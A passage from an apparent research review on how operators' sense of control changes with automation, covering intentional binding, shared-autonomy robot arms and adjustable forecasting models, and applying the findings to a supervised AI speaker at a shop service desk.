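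The result is weaker evidence against questionnaires than You and colleagues' conclusion implies. With about 19 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, and the two-statement questionnaire had low reliability. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that a good measure of agency should rise with actual control. If people who can move only a head really feel as much in control as people who can also move the arms, the questionnaires were accurate.

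You and colleagues propose asking people what share of their commands the avatar carried out as intended. This question would be useful for the "greet" button, where the words spoken can differ from the command. It wouldn't solve the problem of expectations, because the head-only group could still truthfully answer "all of them". A researcher would also have to ask how much of the conversation the operator could have changed.

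### Intentional binding

When people press a button and hear a tone shortly afterwards, they tend to judge the press as later than it was and the tone as earlier, so the two seem closer together. This effect is called *intentional binding*. Researchers have used its size as an indirect sign of agency, including in studies of automation, because they can measure it without asking people about control.

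Wen and colleagues describe the original procedure, in which participants watch a clock hand that goes round once every 2.56 seconds and report where it was when an event occurred. They do this in four blocks. In one, they press a button that has no effect and report the time of the press. In another, they only hear a tone and report its time. In the other two, their press causes a tone 250 milliseconds later, and they report the time of the press in one and of the tone in the other.

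The numbers below are invented. Suppose the "greet" button sounds a tone 250 milliseconds after the operator presses it. Each entry is the operator's average error in judging when an event happened, with a minus sign if they judged it too early.

| Event | Error when it happens alone | Error when the press causes the tone | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | −10 ms | +15 ms | 25 ms later |
| Tone | +20 ms | −40 ms | 60 ms earlier |

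The action binding is 15 − (−10) = 25 milliseconds and the effect binding is 20 − (−40) = 60 milliseconds. Some researchers add the two, here giving 85 milliseconds, a sum that *Beyond the “urge to move”* calls composite binding and treats with some caution. The errors for the events alone would make the gap between the press and the tone seem 250 + 20 + 10 = 280 milliseconds long. When the press causes the tone, the gap seems 250 − 40 − 15 = 195 milliseconds long, which is 85 milliseconds less.

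Many experimenters now use a quicker method and ask people to estimate the gap itself, but they still need a comparison condition. Suppose the operator estimates the gap at 200 milliseconds both after pressing the button and after a researcher has pushed their finger down on it. Both estimates are shorter than the real gap, but the difference between them is zero, so they show no binding that depends on acting voluntarily. Kong, Vernet and Farnè (2026), in *The sense of agency in near and far space*, criticize studies that treat the raw error as binding, because people misjudge short intervals for many reasons.

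Binding and ratings often give different results. Mariano and colleagues collected both after every press, with the bulb lighting up 200, 400 or 600 milliseconds later. In half the trials, an experimenter pushed the participant's finger down. In both experiments, each with 35 participants, people rated voluntary presses much higher. Binding appeared only in the experiment where the avatar's hands moved with the participant's own, and only at 200 milliseconds. At 600 milliseconds it reversed, and the gap seemed shorter after an involuntary press.

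Mariano and colleagues attribute the difference between the experiments to the moving hands. That may be right, but the second group had also practised in front of a virtual mirror and answered by touching a virtual panel instead of using a keypad.

### Agency or only causation?

Binding could serve as a measure of agency if it depended on intending the action, and the earliest evidence suggested that it did. *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* recounts that when Haggard and colleagues used a magnetic pulse to the brain to make people's fingers move, the movement and the tone seemed further apart in time. The paper also mentions that binding disappeared when people came to believe that their action hadn't caused the event, which fits less well with the idea that binding depends on intention.

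The competing explanation is *causal binding*. According to *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019), a NeuroBanter blog post by one of the researchers in the dispute, the brain perceives events as closer together in time and space when it takes them to have a common cause. A voluntary press would then bind to its tone because it causes the tone, and the intention would not add to the binding.

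Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019) tried to separate the two in *Intentional binding without intentional action*, using virtual reality to show people the same event with and without an action of their own. Participants pressed a button themselves, watched a virtual hand press it, or saw the button go down by itself. Binding was as strong when they watched the hand as when they pressed the button, although they reported more agency when they pressed it. Binding was weaker when the button moved by itself.

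Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, repeated the experiment and got a different result. They suspected that mixing short and long delays had drawn people's estimates towards the middle and hidden a real difference, so they first tested each delay in a separate run. Across delays of 200, 400 and 800 milliseconds, their 26 participants' estimates averaged 271 milliseconds after pressing the button, 335 after watching the hand press it and 308 when the button moved by itself. Voluntary presses also produced more compression in a second experiment with mixed delays, so the mixing can't be the whole reason Suzuki and colleagues found no difference. A third, more exact repetition also failed to reproduce their findings.

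Kong and colleagues' results support the causal explanation of binding. Participants pressed a button to light a virtual bulb, had an experimenter push their finger down on the button, or watched a bulb appear and then light up. Both kinds of press produced more binding than watching, but there was no sign that voluntary presses produced more than involuntary ones. With the bulb at 45 centimetres, the data were about nine times more likely if the two kinds of press had the same effect than if voluntary presses produced more binding.

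Kong and colleagues also asked whether agency weakens when the effect is further away, which would matter for anyone who works through a robot in another building. An earlier study by Mariano and others had reported stronger binding for near effects. Kong and colleagues calculate that the advantage was about 11 milliseconds on a computer screen and 1 millisecond on a real table, and note that the earlier study never tested this difference directly. Their own experiment found no good evidence that agency weakened when the bulb was moved from 45 centimetres to 4.5 metres away. An operator in another city is much further from the robot than that, but the operator's screen is always close.

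Even the result with the magnetic pulse is ambiguous. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* argues that causal inference explains why the events seemed further apart, while a lack of intention would explain only why they didn't seem closer. The review adds that when studies do find an effect of intention, it is rather small. It is also unclear whether binding reflects the predictions of the comparator model. *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action* concluded that controlling when the event happens may be enough to produce binding.

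A perceived causal link probably accounts for most of the binding in these experiments, and intention may add to it in some of them. Suzuki and colleagues ask researchers who use binding to study agency to show a larger effect than causation alone would produce. For the "greet" button, an experimenter could compare the binding when operators press it themselves with the binding when they watch a colleague press it. Equal binding in the two cases would show only that the operators believe the button works.

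An operator may believe that a button controls the robot when it does nothing. A fake Approve button could produce high ratings of control, and possibly intentional binding, until the operator discovers that it is fake. To test whether the operator actually has control, somebody has to press Reject and see whether the robot stays silent.

### Choosing a measure for a conversation

In the kettle conversation, the operator approves the offer of an exchange. The robot starts speaking a second later and talks for five seconds. The customer thinks about it, asks whether she needs the box, and agrees. The effect that matters to the operator may come half a minute after the click, and the customer, the AI and the shop's policy all contribute to it.

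Most indirect measures are unsuited to this. Wen and colleagues advise against using the faintness of self-made sensations, the effect that makes it hard to tickle yourself, for delays over 200 milliseconds. The binding experiments described above used delays of 150 to 800 milliseconds, and Mariano and colleagues found binding only at the shortest of theirs. Binding could at most help to study the gap between the click and the start of the robot's voice, in a system that responds fast enough. Measuring it would also take a lot of the operator's time. In Wiesing and Zimmermann's first experiment, each participant judged 306 intervals in the main task, in a session of about an hour. With electrodes on the scalp, the operator wouldn't have to answer questions, but Wen and colleagues describe research on such signals as in its infancy, and muscle activity disturbs them, which is a problem if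 the operator has to talk.

Ratings are a better choice if the questions separate the parts of the conversation. After an exchange, a researcher could ask the operator how much they decided what the customer heard, how much they decided when she heard it, and how much they caused her to agree. A fourth question, whether they could have stopped the robot, would distinguish an operator who approves each sentence from one who has no way to intervene. An operator who only monitors might give low ratings on the first three questions and a high one on the last, and a single question about control would not show this difference. Researchers could also use the control statements from the TARX scale at the end of the shift, once they have tested them with a robot that talks by itself.

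The number of arrangements each operator tries also affects the answers. Operators who try several may rate them differently just because they notice that the arrangements differ. Those who try only one may judge it against what they were told to expect, as You and colleagues' participants perhaps did. A researcher could have every operator try all the arrangements and include one of them twice under different names. If operators rate the two identical versions differently, the names are affecting their answers. The operators' ratings can then be compared with the system's log of how often an edit, a rejection or a takeover changed what the customer heard.

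## Laboratory experiments on automation and the sense of control

Earlier studies of the sense of control compared people who acted with people who didn't. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) varied how much of the task the computer did. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, none with particular expertise in flying, watched a simulated aircraft follow its route. A red circle marked any other aircraft that got in the way. The participant or the computer then chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and engaged it. A green light and a sound confirmed the command, and after 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds a message reported whether it had worked.

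The computer always spotted the conflict. The remaining steps gave four levels of automation, which correspond roughly to arrangements at the service desk.

| Chooses the heading | Sets it | Engages it | At the service desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | Person | Operator decides, writes and sends the answer |
| Computer | Person | Person | AI recommends an exchange, operator writes and sends the offer |
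| Computer | Computer | Person | AI writes the offer, operator clicks Approve |
| Computer | Computer | Computer | Operator watches |

Participants did a block of nine trials at each level of automation. After each trial they estimated the time between when the command was engaged and when the message appeared, and after each block they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. With every step up in automation, the ratings fell and the estimates grew longer. Berberian and colleagues took the longer estimates as a sign of weaker intentional binding, and so of a weaker sense of control.

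At three of the four levels, participants pressed the same button and waited through the same delays, but they had done different amounts beforehand. Berberian and colleagues concluded that choosing and preparing an action add to the sense of control. In the three experiments of *Investigating the Prospective Sense of Agency*, making it harder to select an action also lowered people's judgements of control. A review, *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, describes an experiment in which people felt most in control when they had the most actions to choose from, and least when they had only one. An operator with a single draft on the screen and a queue of customers is close to having only one action to choose from.

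The ratings are more convincing than the time estimates. Automation did not significantly affect the estimates at 750 milliseconds, although binding in other experiments tends to weaken with longer delays. Berberian and colleagues suggest that each task has its own range of delays at which binding occurs. Alternatively, people who have just worked out a heading may pay less attention to the clock than people who have only watched. Berberian and colleagues also report an average correlation of −0.84 between each person's estimates and ratings. Each correlation is calculated from only four pairs of values, and any two measures that change steadily with automation would be strongly correlated.

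### Help that people don't notice

*The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015) reports an experiment in which people felt more in control when the computer ignored many of their commands. Seventeen students used the left and right arrow keys to steer a moving dot into a square as quickly as possible. The dot responded after 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. In half the trials, whenever the dot was heading less than 90 degrees away from the square, the computer ignored any key press that would have turned it further off course. The researchers didn't tell the students about this help, but did warn them that the dot would sometimes respond late or be out of their control.

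| Delay | Commands ignored in assisted trials | Time to reach the square with help | Felt control with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 31.5% | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| 400 ms | 43.5% | Shorter | Higher |
| 700 ms | 50.4% | Shorter | Higher |

Only one student noticed that the dot ignored many commands when it was heading for the square. Wen and colleagues attribute the ratings to *goal-directed inference*, in which people who reach their goal conclude that they were in control. A statistical model of the data supported this, with help increasing felt control only by improving performance. This doesn't prove that performance caused the feeling, because the experimenters measured both without manipulating either. Performance also can't fully explain the ratings, because students with help and a 400-millisecond delay felt less in control than they did without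 help at 100 milliseconds, even though they did about as well.

Luck can have the same effect. In *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency* (Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe, 2018), people steered a dot past obstacles to a target that switched unpredictably between white and blue. They succeeded if the target was white when they arrived and failed if it was blue. People did almost the same thing in both cases, but they felt more in control after a success. An operator who approves a robot's offer of an exchange may likewise feel more in control if the customer thanks the robot than if she walks out.

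Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, looked for the point at which help becomes too much. In two experiments with 30 people each, participants used a joystick to keep a cursor at the centre of a bar that moved and changed width. The computer removed a fixed share of their error. If *a* is the level of automation, from 0 to 1, the cursor appeared at

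displayed position = (1 − *a*) × joystick position + *a* × centre of the bar

A person who was 200 pixels off saw an error of 134 pixels at 33 percent automation and 20 pixels at 90 percent. At 100 percent, the cursor stayed in the centre whatever the person did. Nobody told the participants about this. The cursor disappeared if they stopped moving it for more than a second, so they had to keep steering even when steering had no effect. In two other conditions, the computer made the error larger.

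After each trial, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they had controlled the cursor and how well they had done. The table compares the control ratings with those for unassisted steering. The last column gives the average difference divided by how much that difference varied from person to person.

| Level of automation | Felt control compared with unassisted steering | Size of difference |
|---|---|---|
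| −66% (error enlarged) | Lower | 0.75 |
| −33% (error enlarged) | No significant difference | 0.44 |
| 33% | Higher | 0.65 |
| 66% | No significant difference | 0.39 |
| 80% | No significant difference | 0.33 |
| 85% | No significant difference | 0.32 |
| 90% | No significant difference | 0.26 |
| 95% | Lower | 0.54 |
| 100% | Lower | 0.58 and 0.64 in the two experiments |

People rated their performance far above unassisted steering at every level of help, including 100 percent. At that level, they could see that the cursor was doing well but no longer attributed its success to themselves. Ueda and colleagues explain this with the comparator model. When people get a little help, the mismatch with their predictions is too small to notice, so good results raise their sense of control, but nearly complete help makes the mismatch obvious.

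They suggest that a small contribution from operators may be enough to maintain their sense of control while automation brings the greatest gain in performance. This goes somewhat beyond the data, because only the 33 percent level produced higher ratings than unassisted steering, and the lack of a significant difference at 80 to 90 percent doesn't show that people felt equally in control there.

High automation also creates a safety problem. At 90 percent, the screen hid nine tenths of each person's error, so they had little chance to correct their steering. In the recordings Ueda and colleagues show, the joystick strayed further from the target as automation increased. If the automation had suddenly switched off, the cursor would have jumped to wherever the joystick was pointing. Something similar could happen at the service desk if an operator kept typing "ninety days" and the AI speaker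 quietly changed it to "thirty". The operator would feel in control and the customers would get the right answer, but the operator would never learn the rule.

### Robot arms that share the steering

A robot arm can also combine a person's movements with its own plan. Takechi, Nakamura and colleagues (2022), in *The Sense of Agency, Sense of Body Ownership*, had 20 people pick up balls with an arm that copied the movements of a tracker on their hand. The person's share of the steering was 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. In half of the mixed conditions, the robot aimed for the same ball as the person, and in the other half for the one next to it. Participants rated their sense of control over the arm on a 100-point scale.

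When the person and the robot were aiming for the same ball, the person's sense of control generally rose with their share of the control. The median rating was slightly higher at a 75 percent share than at 100 percent. Takechi and colleagues took this to suggest that people felt more in control with some help, but they report no significant difference between the two levels.

Participants with 0, 25 or 50 percent of the steering felt much less in control when the robot's target was a different ball from theirs than when both targets were the same. With 75 percent, the difference was not significant. The reason is that when the targets differed, the arm always picked up the robot's ball if participants had 50 percent of the steering or less, so even half of the steering gave them no say in the choice of ball. They had no way to find this out when both targets were the same.

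Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, tested 24 people with an arm of the kind that could help someone with a disability to pick things up. Participants guided it to a small can of tomato paste with a joystick. The system mixed their direction with the straight line to the can:

movement = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × person's command

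The robot's share of the steering, α, ran from 0, where the person steered alone, to 1, where the robot chose the direction. Ueda and colleagues' experiment used the same kind of mixture, but in this one people felt less in control as the robot's share rose. Participants rated four statements from 1 to 5, such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm." Further tests suggested that ratings changed most at middle values of α and little near 0 or 1.

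Even at α = 1, the arm moved only while the person pushed the joystick, so they could stop it by letting go. An operator with a working stop button is in the same position when the AI speaker chooses all the words. None of the four statements people rated was about stopping. The low ratings therefore show that people felt, correctly, that they weren't steering, but not that they felt unable to intervene.

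Collier and colleagues propose tracking this loss of control during use by measuring the angle between the direction the person asks for and the direction the arm moves. If the person pushes right and the robot's command is forward, with equal strength, the angle is 18 degrees at α = 0.25, 45 degrees at 0.5 and 72 degrees at 0.75. If both commands are forward, the angle is zero at every level of α. Larger angles tended to go with lower ratings. Collier and colleagues suggest that the angle captures only the immediate feeling of agency, not the considered judgement.

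### The price of better performance

Collier and colleagues also compared how much control people felt with the length of the arm's path. People who felt more in control tended to take longer, less efficient paths (r = 0.52), which suggests a trade-off between performance and the sense of control. But this correlation pools all five levels of help. More help shortened the path and lowered the ratings, so the two would be correlated even if neither affected the other. In some trials with a lot of help, the arm took a nearly straight path and people still rated their control above the neutral midpoint.

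The same people later picked up a water bottle and a golf ball, and this time they could set α themselves with a dial. The average setting was at or near 0.5 in about 54 percent of the 192 trials, around 1 in 20 percent, and 0, meaning no help, in 5 percent. The dial started at 0.5 each time, and in two thirds of the trials nobody moved it during the task, so much of the apparent preference for the middle may be due to the starting position.

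There is a trade-off only if manual control feels good, and with a poor enough interface it may not. In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026) had 30 healthy adults work in pairs to serve themselves food and drink in a simulated kitchen. Each person directed a robot with their gaze and with brain signals recorded by scalp electrodes. They imagined a movement to choose between two options, and clenched their jaw to switch to the other one.

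In *assisted teleoperation*, participants drove the robot by looking at direction zones on the screen and chose each object and action. In *shared autonomy*, they looked at a place and the robot went there by itself. In *full automation*, they only chose a meal and a drink.

| | Assisted teleoperation | Shared autonomy | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that finished the task correctly | 2 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
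| Average completion time | 483 seconds | 425 seconds | 151 seconds |
| Average time spent giving commands | 250 seconds | 143 seconds | 17 seconds |

Full automation also had the lowest workload and the best ratings for ease of use, and participants generally preferred it. The level of autonomy had a barely significant overall effect on how much in control people felt (p = 0.046), but no two levels differed significantly. The difference closest to significance was a higher score for shared autonomy than for full automation (p = 0.065). Feelings of helplessness didn't differ significantly either.

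Douglas and colleagues write in their introduction that people rated assisted teleoperation significantly worse for the sense of agency, but their own comparisons don't support this. In the press article *Brain-controlled assistive robots work best when they share the workload with users*, Setionago (2026) writes that full automation left people feeling less in control, which may be true, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

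It is also unclear how much control people had. In separate tests, the software identified the imagined movement correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Full automation relied on this signal alone to select the meal, while shared autonomy first used the more dependable eye tracker to pick out the object. Douglas and colleagues acknowledge that a version of full automation that used the eye tracker might have given people more control over the meal with no more work.

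People who depend on such robots may also value control more than healthy volunteers do. Collier and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people with spinal cord injuries used an assistive arm over three weeks. Full autonomy took them significantly less effort, but their average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* mentions users of brain-controlled devices who wanted more control even though a highly autonomous system could outperform them. An employee who supervises a refund robot may care less about control, because they lose little if the robot takes over a task they never enjoyed.

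### Steering a copy of the robot

Engineers can also remove the trade-off by deceiving the operator. With a method called *illusory control*, the operator drives a virtual robot through a computer model of the building, and the virtual robot obeys every command. The real robot follows it at a distance, steering itself around obstacles and stopping if it is about to hit something. The operator's screen shows only the model, not these detours.

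When the real robot falls too far behind, the system slows the operator down by slowing the virtual robot, blurring the picture or placing an imaginary obstacle in the way. The operator steers around the obstacle and, if the trick works, thinks the delay was their own decision.

In a preliminary test, nine people tried illusory control, ordinary remote control, and a shared system in which the robot openly changed course to avoid obstacles. They agreed more strongly that the robot was "working according to my will" with illusory control than with either of the other systems. They also finished sooner with illusory control than with ordinary remote control.

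The test can't show that the real robot would have arrived sooner, because the timer measured only the virtual drive, in which people could pass through obstacles. The "real" robot was also simulated. Participants noticed the system's attempts to slow them down, and some found these surprising or inconvenient. Five of the nine participants knew beforehand how the method worked. Their results did not differ significantly from those of the other four, but a difference would have been hard to detect in such small groups.

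This is a more elaborate version of the false Approve button. The operator controls a picture of the robot, and the software determines how closely it matches the real one. At a service desk, the equivalent would be a screen that shows the operator's exact words while the AI speaker tells the customer something else. The operator would be satisfied until the customer came back to complain about a promise that wasn't in the transcript. An operator can't reasonably be held responsible for words that the system hid from them. The review *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* says designers need to weigh assistance against the sense of agency with particular care when the supervisor is held responsible for failures.

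### Why the results differ

The experiments varied several things at once, so part of the disagreement may come from the designs.

| Experiment | Did people know about the help? | Did the machine share their aim? | What they kept doing | Felt control as automation increased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berberian and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Less at each level, then nothing | Fell at every step |
| Wen and colleagues | One of 17 noticed | Yes | Pressing keys | Rose when help improved performance |
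| Ueda and colleagues | Nobody told them | Yes, in the assisted conditions | Moving a joystick | Rose at 33%, fell below manual at 95% |
| Takechi and colleagues | Not reported | In half the mixed conditions | Moving a hand | Generally fell, further if aims differed |
| Collier and colleagues | Yes | Yes, though not always the same path | Pushing a joystick | Fell |
| Douglas and colleagues | Yes | Yes, if the software read the choice correctly | Giving fewer commands | No clear difference between levels |

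Whether people notice the help seems important. Collier and colleagues' participants had practised with the system and could usually tell two levels of help apart if α differed by 0.2 or more. After each pair of trials, the researchers asked them which trial had involved more help and how much control they had felt in the second. Being asked both questions together probably encouraged participants to give themselves less credit.

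Knowing about a machine's help doesn't by itself stop people from feeling more in control. Ueda and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Inoue, Takeda and Kimura in which help raised felt control even after participants had learned about it. In a computer game that Wen and colleagues describe, people felt more in control when the rules counted near misses as hits, even though they knew this was helping them. Knowing in general that a machine helps may matter less than seeing it do something different from what they just asked for.

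Takechi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on this point, because they changed the robot's goal while keeping its share of the steering the same. A person who wants the left-hand ball can overlook a lot of interference on the way to it, but not an arm that picks up the right-hand one. In an intermediate case, the robot has the right goal but takes a route the person wouldn't have chosen. Such disagreement over the route may explain why Collier and colleagues' results differ from those of Ueda and colleagues, where the cursor had only one correct position at any moment and the person was already trying to reach it.

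Continuous action probably helps people take credit for the result, because they can connect it to their own movements. Berberian and colleagues' participants had less to do at each higher level of automation, and the researchers don't report whether automation made them more successful, so there may have been no improvement to take credit for. But activity alone isn't enough, because Ueda and colleagues' participants still felt a loss of control at 100 percent automation even though they kept moving the joystick.

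Berberian and colleagues also asked a different question from Wen and colleagues. They asked people how strongly they had caused a manoeuvre, while Wen and colleagues asked whether a dot was under their control. Someone who lets a computer choose the heading and then presses the button could reasonably say that they did little to cause the manoeuvre but that it was under their control. Berberian and colleagues also collected only one rating after each block, when the level of automation was obvious. Wen and colleagues and Ueda and colleagues mixed assisted and unassisted trials at random, which made it harder for people to guess what they were supposed to feel.

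An experiment could separate some of these explanations by keeping the task and the level of help constant. The researchers would tell half the participants about the help, and have the machine pursue a different aim in half of each group's trials. None of these experiments varied both what participants were told and the machine's aim.

### From joysticks to sentences

Wen and colleagues' and Ueda and colleagues' results show that people do not always feel less in control as their actual control decreases. An operator could therefore probably feel in control of a good conversation to which they contributed little. Berberian and colleagues' results suggest that this feeling would be weaker if the operator only approved a finished draft than if they had decided on the exchange themselves. It is unknown whether the difference would be large enough to matter over a working day, and Ueda and colleagues'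 trials lasted only 16.6 seconds each.

The percentages don't transfer to conversation. A computer can remove 90 percent of a cursor's error, but it can't combine 90 percent of its own sentence with 10 percent of the operator's in the same way. Suppose the AI drafts a twenty-word reply and the operator changes "ninety" to "thirty". The AI wrote 95 percent of the reply, but the operator decided the only part that mattered to the shop. If the operator had instead rewritten the other nineteen words and left "ninety", they would have written most of the reply and still let the mistake through.

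People can also see at once whether a cursor is in the right place. A friendly refusal can be worded in many acceptable ways, so an operator who asks for one has to read the robot's sentence to know whether it fits. The difference between what the operator meant and what the robot said can't be measured as a simple angle. Small differences in wording may pass unnoticed, as small corrections to a cursor do, or they may irritate an operator who has their own way of talking to customers.

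Giving instructions may also feel different from steering. The review *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* reports that people felt less agency when they ordered someone else to act than when they acted themselves. An operator who types "offer an exchange" is in a similar position, although the experiment's participants were coercing another person.

The automated help in most of these experiments was also reliable. The computer had the correct position of the square, the bar or the can, and it did no harm when people credited the computer or themselves. The closest equivalent to an AI speaker that promises ninety days is Takechi and colleagues' robot reaching for the neighbouring ball, but the person could see that mistake as soon as the arm moved.

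## Experiments on adjusting and overriding automated decisions

In the steering experiments, person and machine acted at the same time, whereas an operator who approves drafts has to accept, change or reject a finished proposal. Researchers have studied this choice mostly with *decision aids*, programs that recommend a forecast or a judgement. They seldom asked whether people felt empowered or overruled by the program. Most recorded whether people used its advice, which is only indirect evidence of how they felt.

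### Forecasts that people can change

Many people stop using a statistical model after seeing it make mistakes, even if their own mistakes are larger. Psychologists call this *algorithm aversion*. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could change its answers. Participants predicted the percentile ranks of 20 real high school students in a maths test, using nine facts about each student. A model made forecasts from the same facts, and participants were told that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants earned larger bonuses for more accurate forecasts.

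Before making any forecasts, most participants had to choose between using the model's forecasts and using their own. Some could only use the model's forecasts unchanged, while others could adjust them within a limit. The first study had 288 people in a university laboratory, and the second had 816 people online.

| Right to change the model's forecasts | Chose the model, first study | Chose the model, second study |
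|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Any 10 of the 20, by any amount | 73% | Not tested |
| All 20, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| All 20, by up to 5 percentiles | Not tested | 71% |
| All 20, by up to 2 percentiles | Not tested | 68% |

Cutting the limit on changes to the model's forecasts from 10 percentiles to 2 made no detectable difference to whether people chose the model. Those who chose it changed its forecasts by less than the limit on average: 5.0, 2.6 and 1.3 percentiles under limits of 10, 5 and 2.

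Being allowed to change a forecast by up to two percentiles gave participants very little control. Even if every change went in the right direction, the average error could fall only from 17.5 to 15.5. The bonus in the second study depended on error in steps of five percentiles, so a participant whose model performed exactly as advertised would have earned 20 cents with or without the changes. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the forecast but cared little about having more. They note that a limit of one percentile might have put some people off, and that a limit of 20 might have attracted more.

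In the first study, another group saw every forecast from the model and could use it as they liked. All the groups with some freedom to change the forecasts made smaller errors than the group that could not change them, because they relied more on the model.

A third study, with 818 people online, tested whether this would last once people had seen the model fail. In the first of two rounds, participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, or adjust them freely. People who couldn't change the forecasts were less satisfied with the procedure than those who could, and limiting the size of the adjustments made little difference to satisfaction.

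Participants then learned how large their errors had been and chose a method for the second round. Of those who had been able to adjust the forecasts, 30 percent chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12 percent of those who had not. Being able to adjust the forecasts therefore made some people more willing to use the model as it was. Part of the difference may have another cause, since the people who had only watched the model had made no forecasts and so had no errors to compare with the model's.

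| Method chosen for the second round | Average error in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |
| Model, unchanged | 18.2 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.5 |

Participants chose their own method here, so differences between the rows may reflect differences between the people who chose each method. But participants were randomly assigned to be offered either limited or free adjustment, and those offered limited adjustment did better as a group.

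Dietvorst and colleagues measured choice, satisfaction and confidence. They didn't ask people how much control they felt, so the desire for control is their explanation of the choices rather than a measured result. The explanation also isn't specific to machines. In a supplementary study, letting people adjust forecasts by up to five percentiles raised the share who chose the model's forecasts from 46 to 69 percent and the share who chose another person's from 21 to 41 percent. An operator might be just as reluctant to pass on a colleague's reply word for word as an AI's.

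### More trust and more compliance

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues repeated the experiment with a new task, predicting how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour. The model was wrong by about 80 bicycles on average. When participants could adjust its predictions by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9 percent chose to use it, compared with 51.1 percent when they couldn't adjust them. This confirms that people are more willing to use a model when they can adjust its predictions within a limit. It doesn't show that a very small adjustment would be enough, because 50 bicycles is more than half of the model's average error.

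Some participants also saw charts of how temperature, time of day and other factors affected the model's predictions. The charts didn't significantly increase the share who chose the model. Of the 280 participants, 68 made smaller errors than the model, and 67 of these had access to its predictions. People can therefore improve on a good model, although some of these participants will have done so by luck, since each made only 20 predictions.

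In three experiments by Westphal, Vössing and colleagues (2023, *Decision control and explanations in human-AI collaboration*), some people could adjust an AI system's recommendations. These people trusted the system more, felt they understood it better and complied more with its recommendations. Explanations had mixed effects, because they showed people how the system reasoned but also made the task more complex. How much the explanations helped depended on a person's ability to handle complex tasks.

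More compliance is an improvement only if the recommendations are good, which the AI speaker's promise of a ninety-day refund is not.

People can also exercise control before the system recommends anything. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites research in which forecasters who could choose the model or its settings were more satisfied and made fewer changes afterwards. The operator could exercise this kind of control by checking the refund rule in the AI speaker's instructions each morning, which might leave fewer drafts to correct in the afternoon.

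### Control through somebody else

A customer who talks with a supervised AI has no Approve button. Her protection, if she has any, is a stranger at a screen. Zysk, Markus and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control*, compared the two kinds of control in an online study of hiring. The 181 participants rated how well three applicants fitted a job, received a recommendation from what they thought was an AI system, and gave a final rating. The researchers measured how far the advice had moved them:

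weight of advice = (final rating − first rating) ÷ (advice − first rating)

Someone who first rates an applicant at 60, is advised that the rating should be 80, and changes it to 65 gives the advice a weight of 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely.

| What participants believed | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|
| The AI gave the advice | 0.06 |
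| The AI gave the advice using priorities they had set, such as work experience | 0.30 |
| A colleague gave the advice with the AI's help | 0.25 |
| The AI gave the advice and an experienced colleague had checked it | 0.33 |

After correction for multiple comparisons, only the last group differed significantly from the first (p = 0.011, threshold 0.0125). The averages for a colleague's check and for setting the priorities oneself are only 0.03 apart, so the significant result doesn't show that the check works better. The statistics reported for the overall test also imply a sample of 187 people, not 181, which is a reason for caution about a result so close to the threshold.

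Participants in every group had the final say, so even the first group had a good deal of control. Zysk and colleagues note that Westphal and colleagues had used a similar arrangement as their high-control condition. Control may therefore mean different things in studies that report that it increases the use of advice.

Both kinds of control in the hiring study were fake. The priorities participants set had no effect on the advice, and the colleague did not exist. Zysk and colleagues suggest that the useless settings may have weakened the effect of direct control. But participants had no way to find out that the colleague's check never happened. A shop that told customers "a member of staff has checked this answer" might persuade them to rely on the answer more, whether or not the operator had read it.

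### The person served and the person at the controls

Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked people directly about the sense of control. Their survey described four versions of a household robot: one that worked entirely by itself, one that learned from its owner's demonstrations, one that a professional drove from elsewhere, and one that the owner drove. For each version, 21 participants rated six statements about matters such as control, predictability and responsibility from 1 to 5. The ratings below are estimates from the researchers' statistical model for a person who hasn't said they trust the third party.

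| Robot | Who programs or drives it | Owner's sense of control |
|---|---|---|
| Driven by the owner | Owner | 3.4 |
| Acts by itself after the owner has taught it | Owner | 2.5 |
| Acts by itself as the manufacturer programmed it | Third party | 1.5 |
| Driven by a professional | Third party | 1.4 |

Involving a third party lowered the ratings more than making the robot autonomous did. Yang and colleagues conclude that an autonomous robot can largely preserve its owner's sense of control if the owner programmed it. That is a generous reading of a 2.5 rating, which is below the midpoint of the scale and about halfway between the ratings for the robot the owner drives and the one the manufacturer programs. The participants were mostly young, educated women who read about the robots but never used them.

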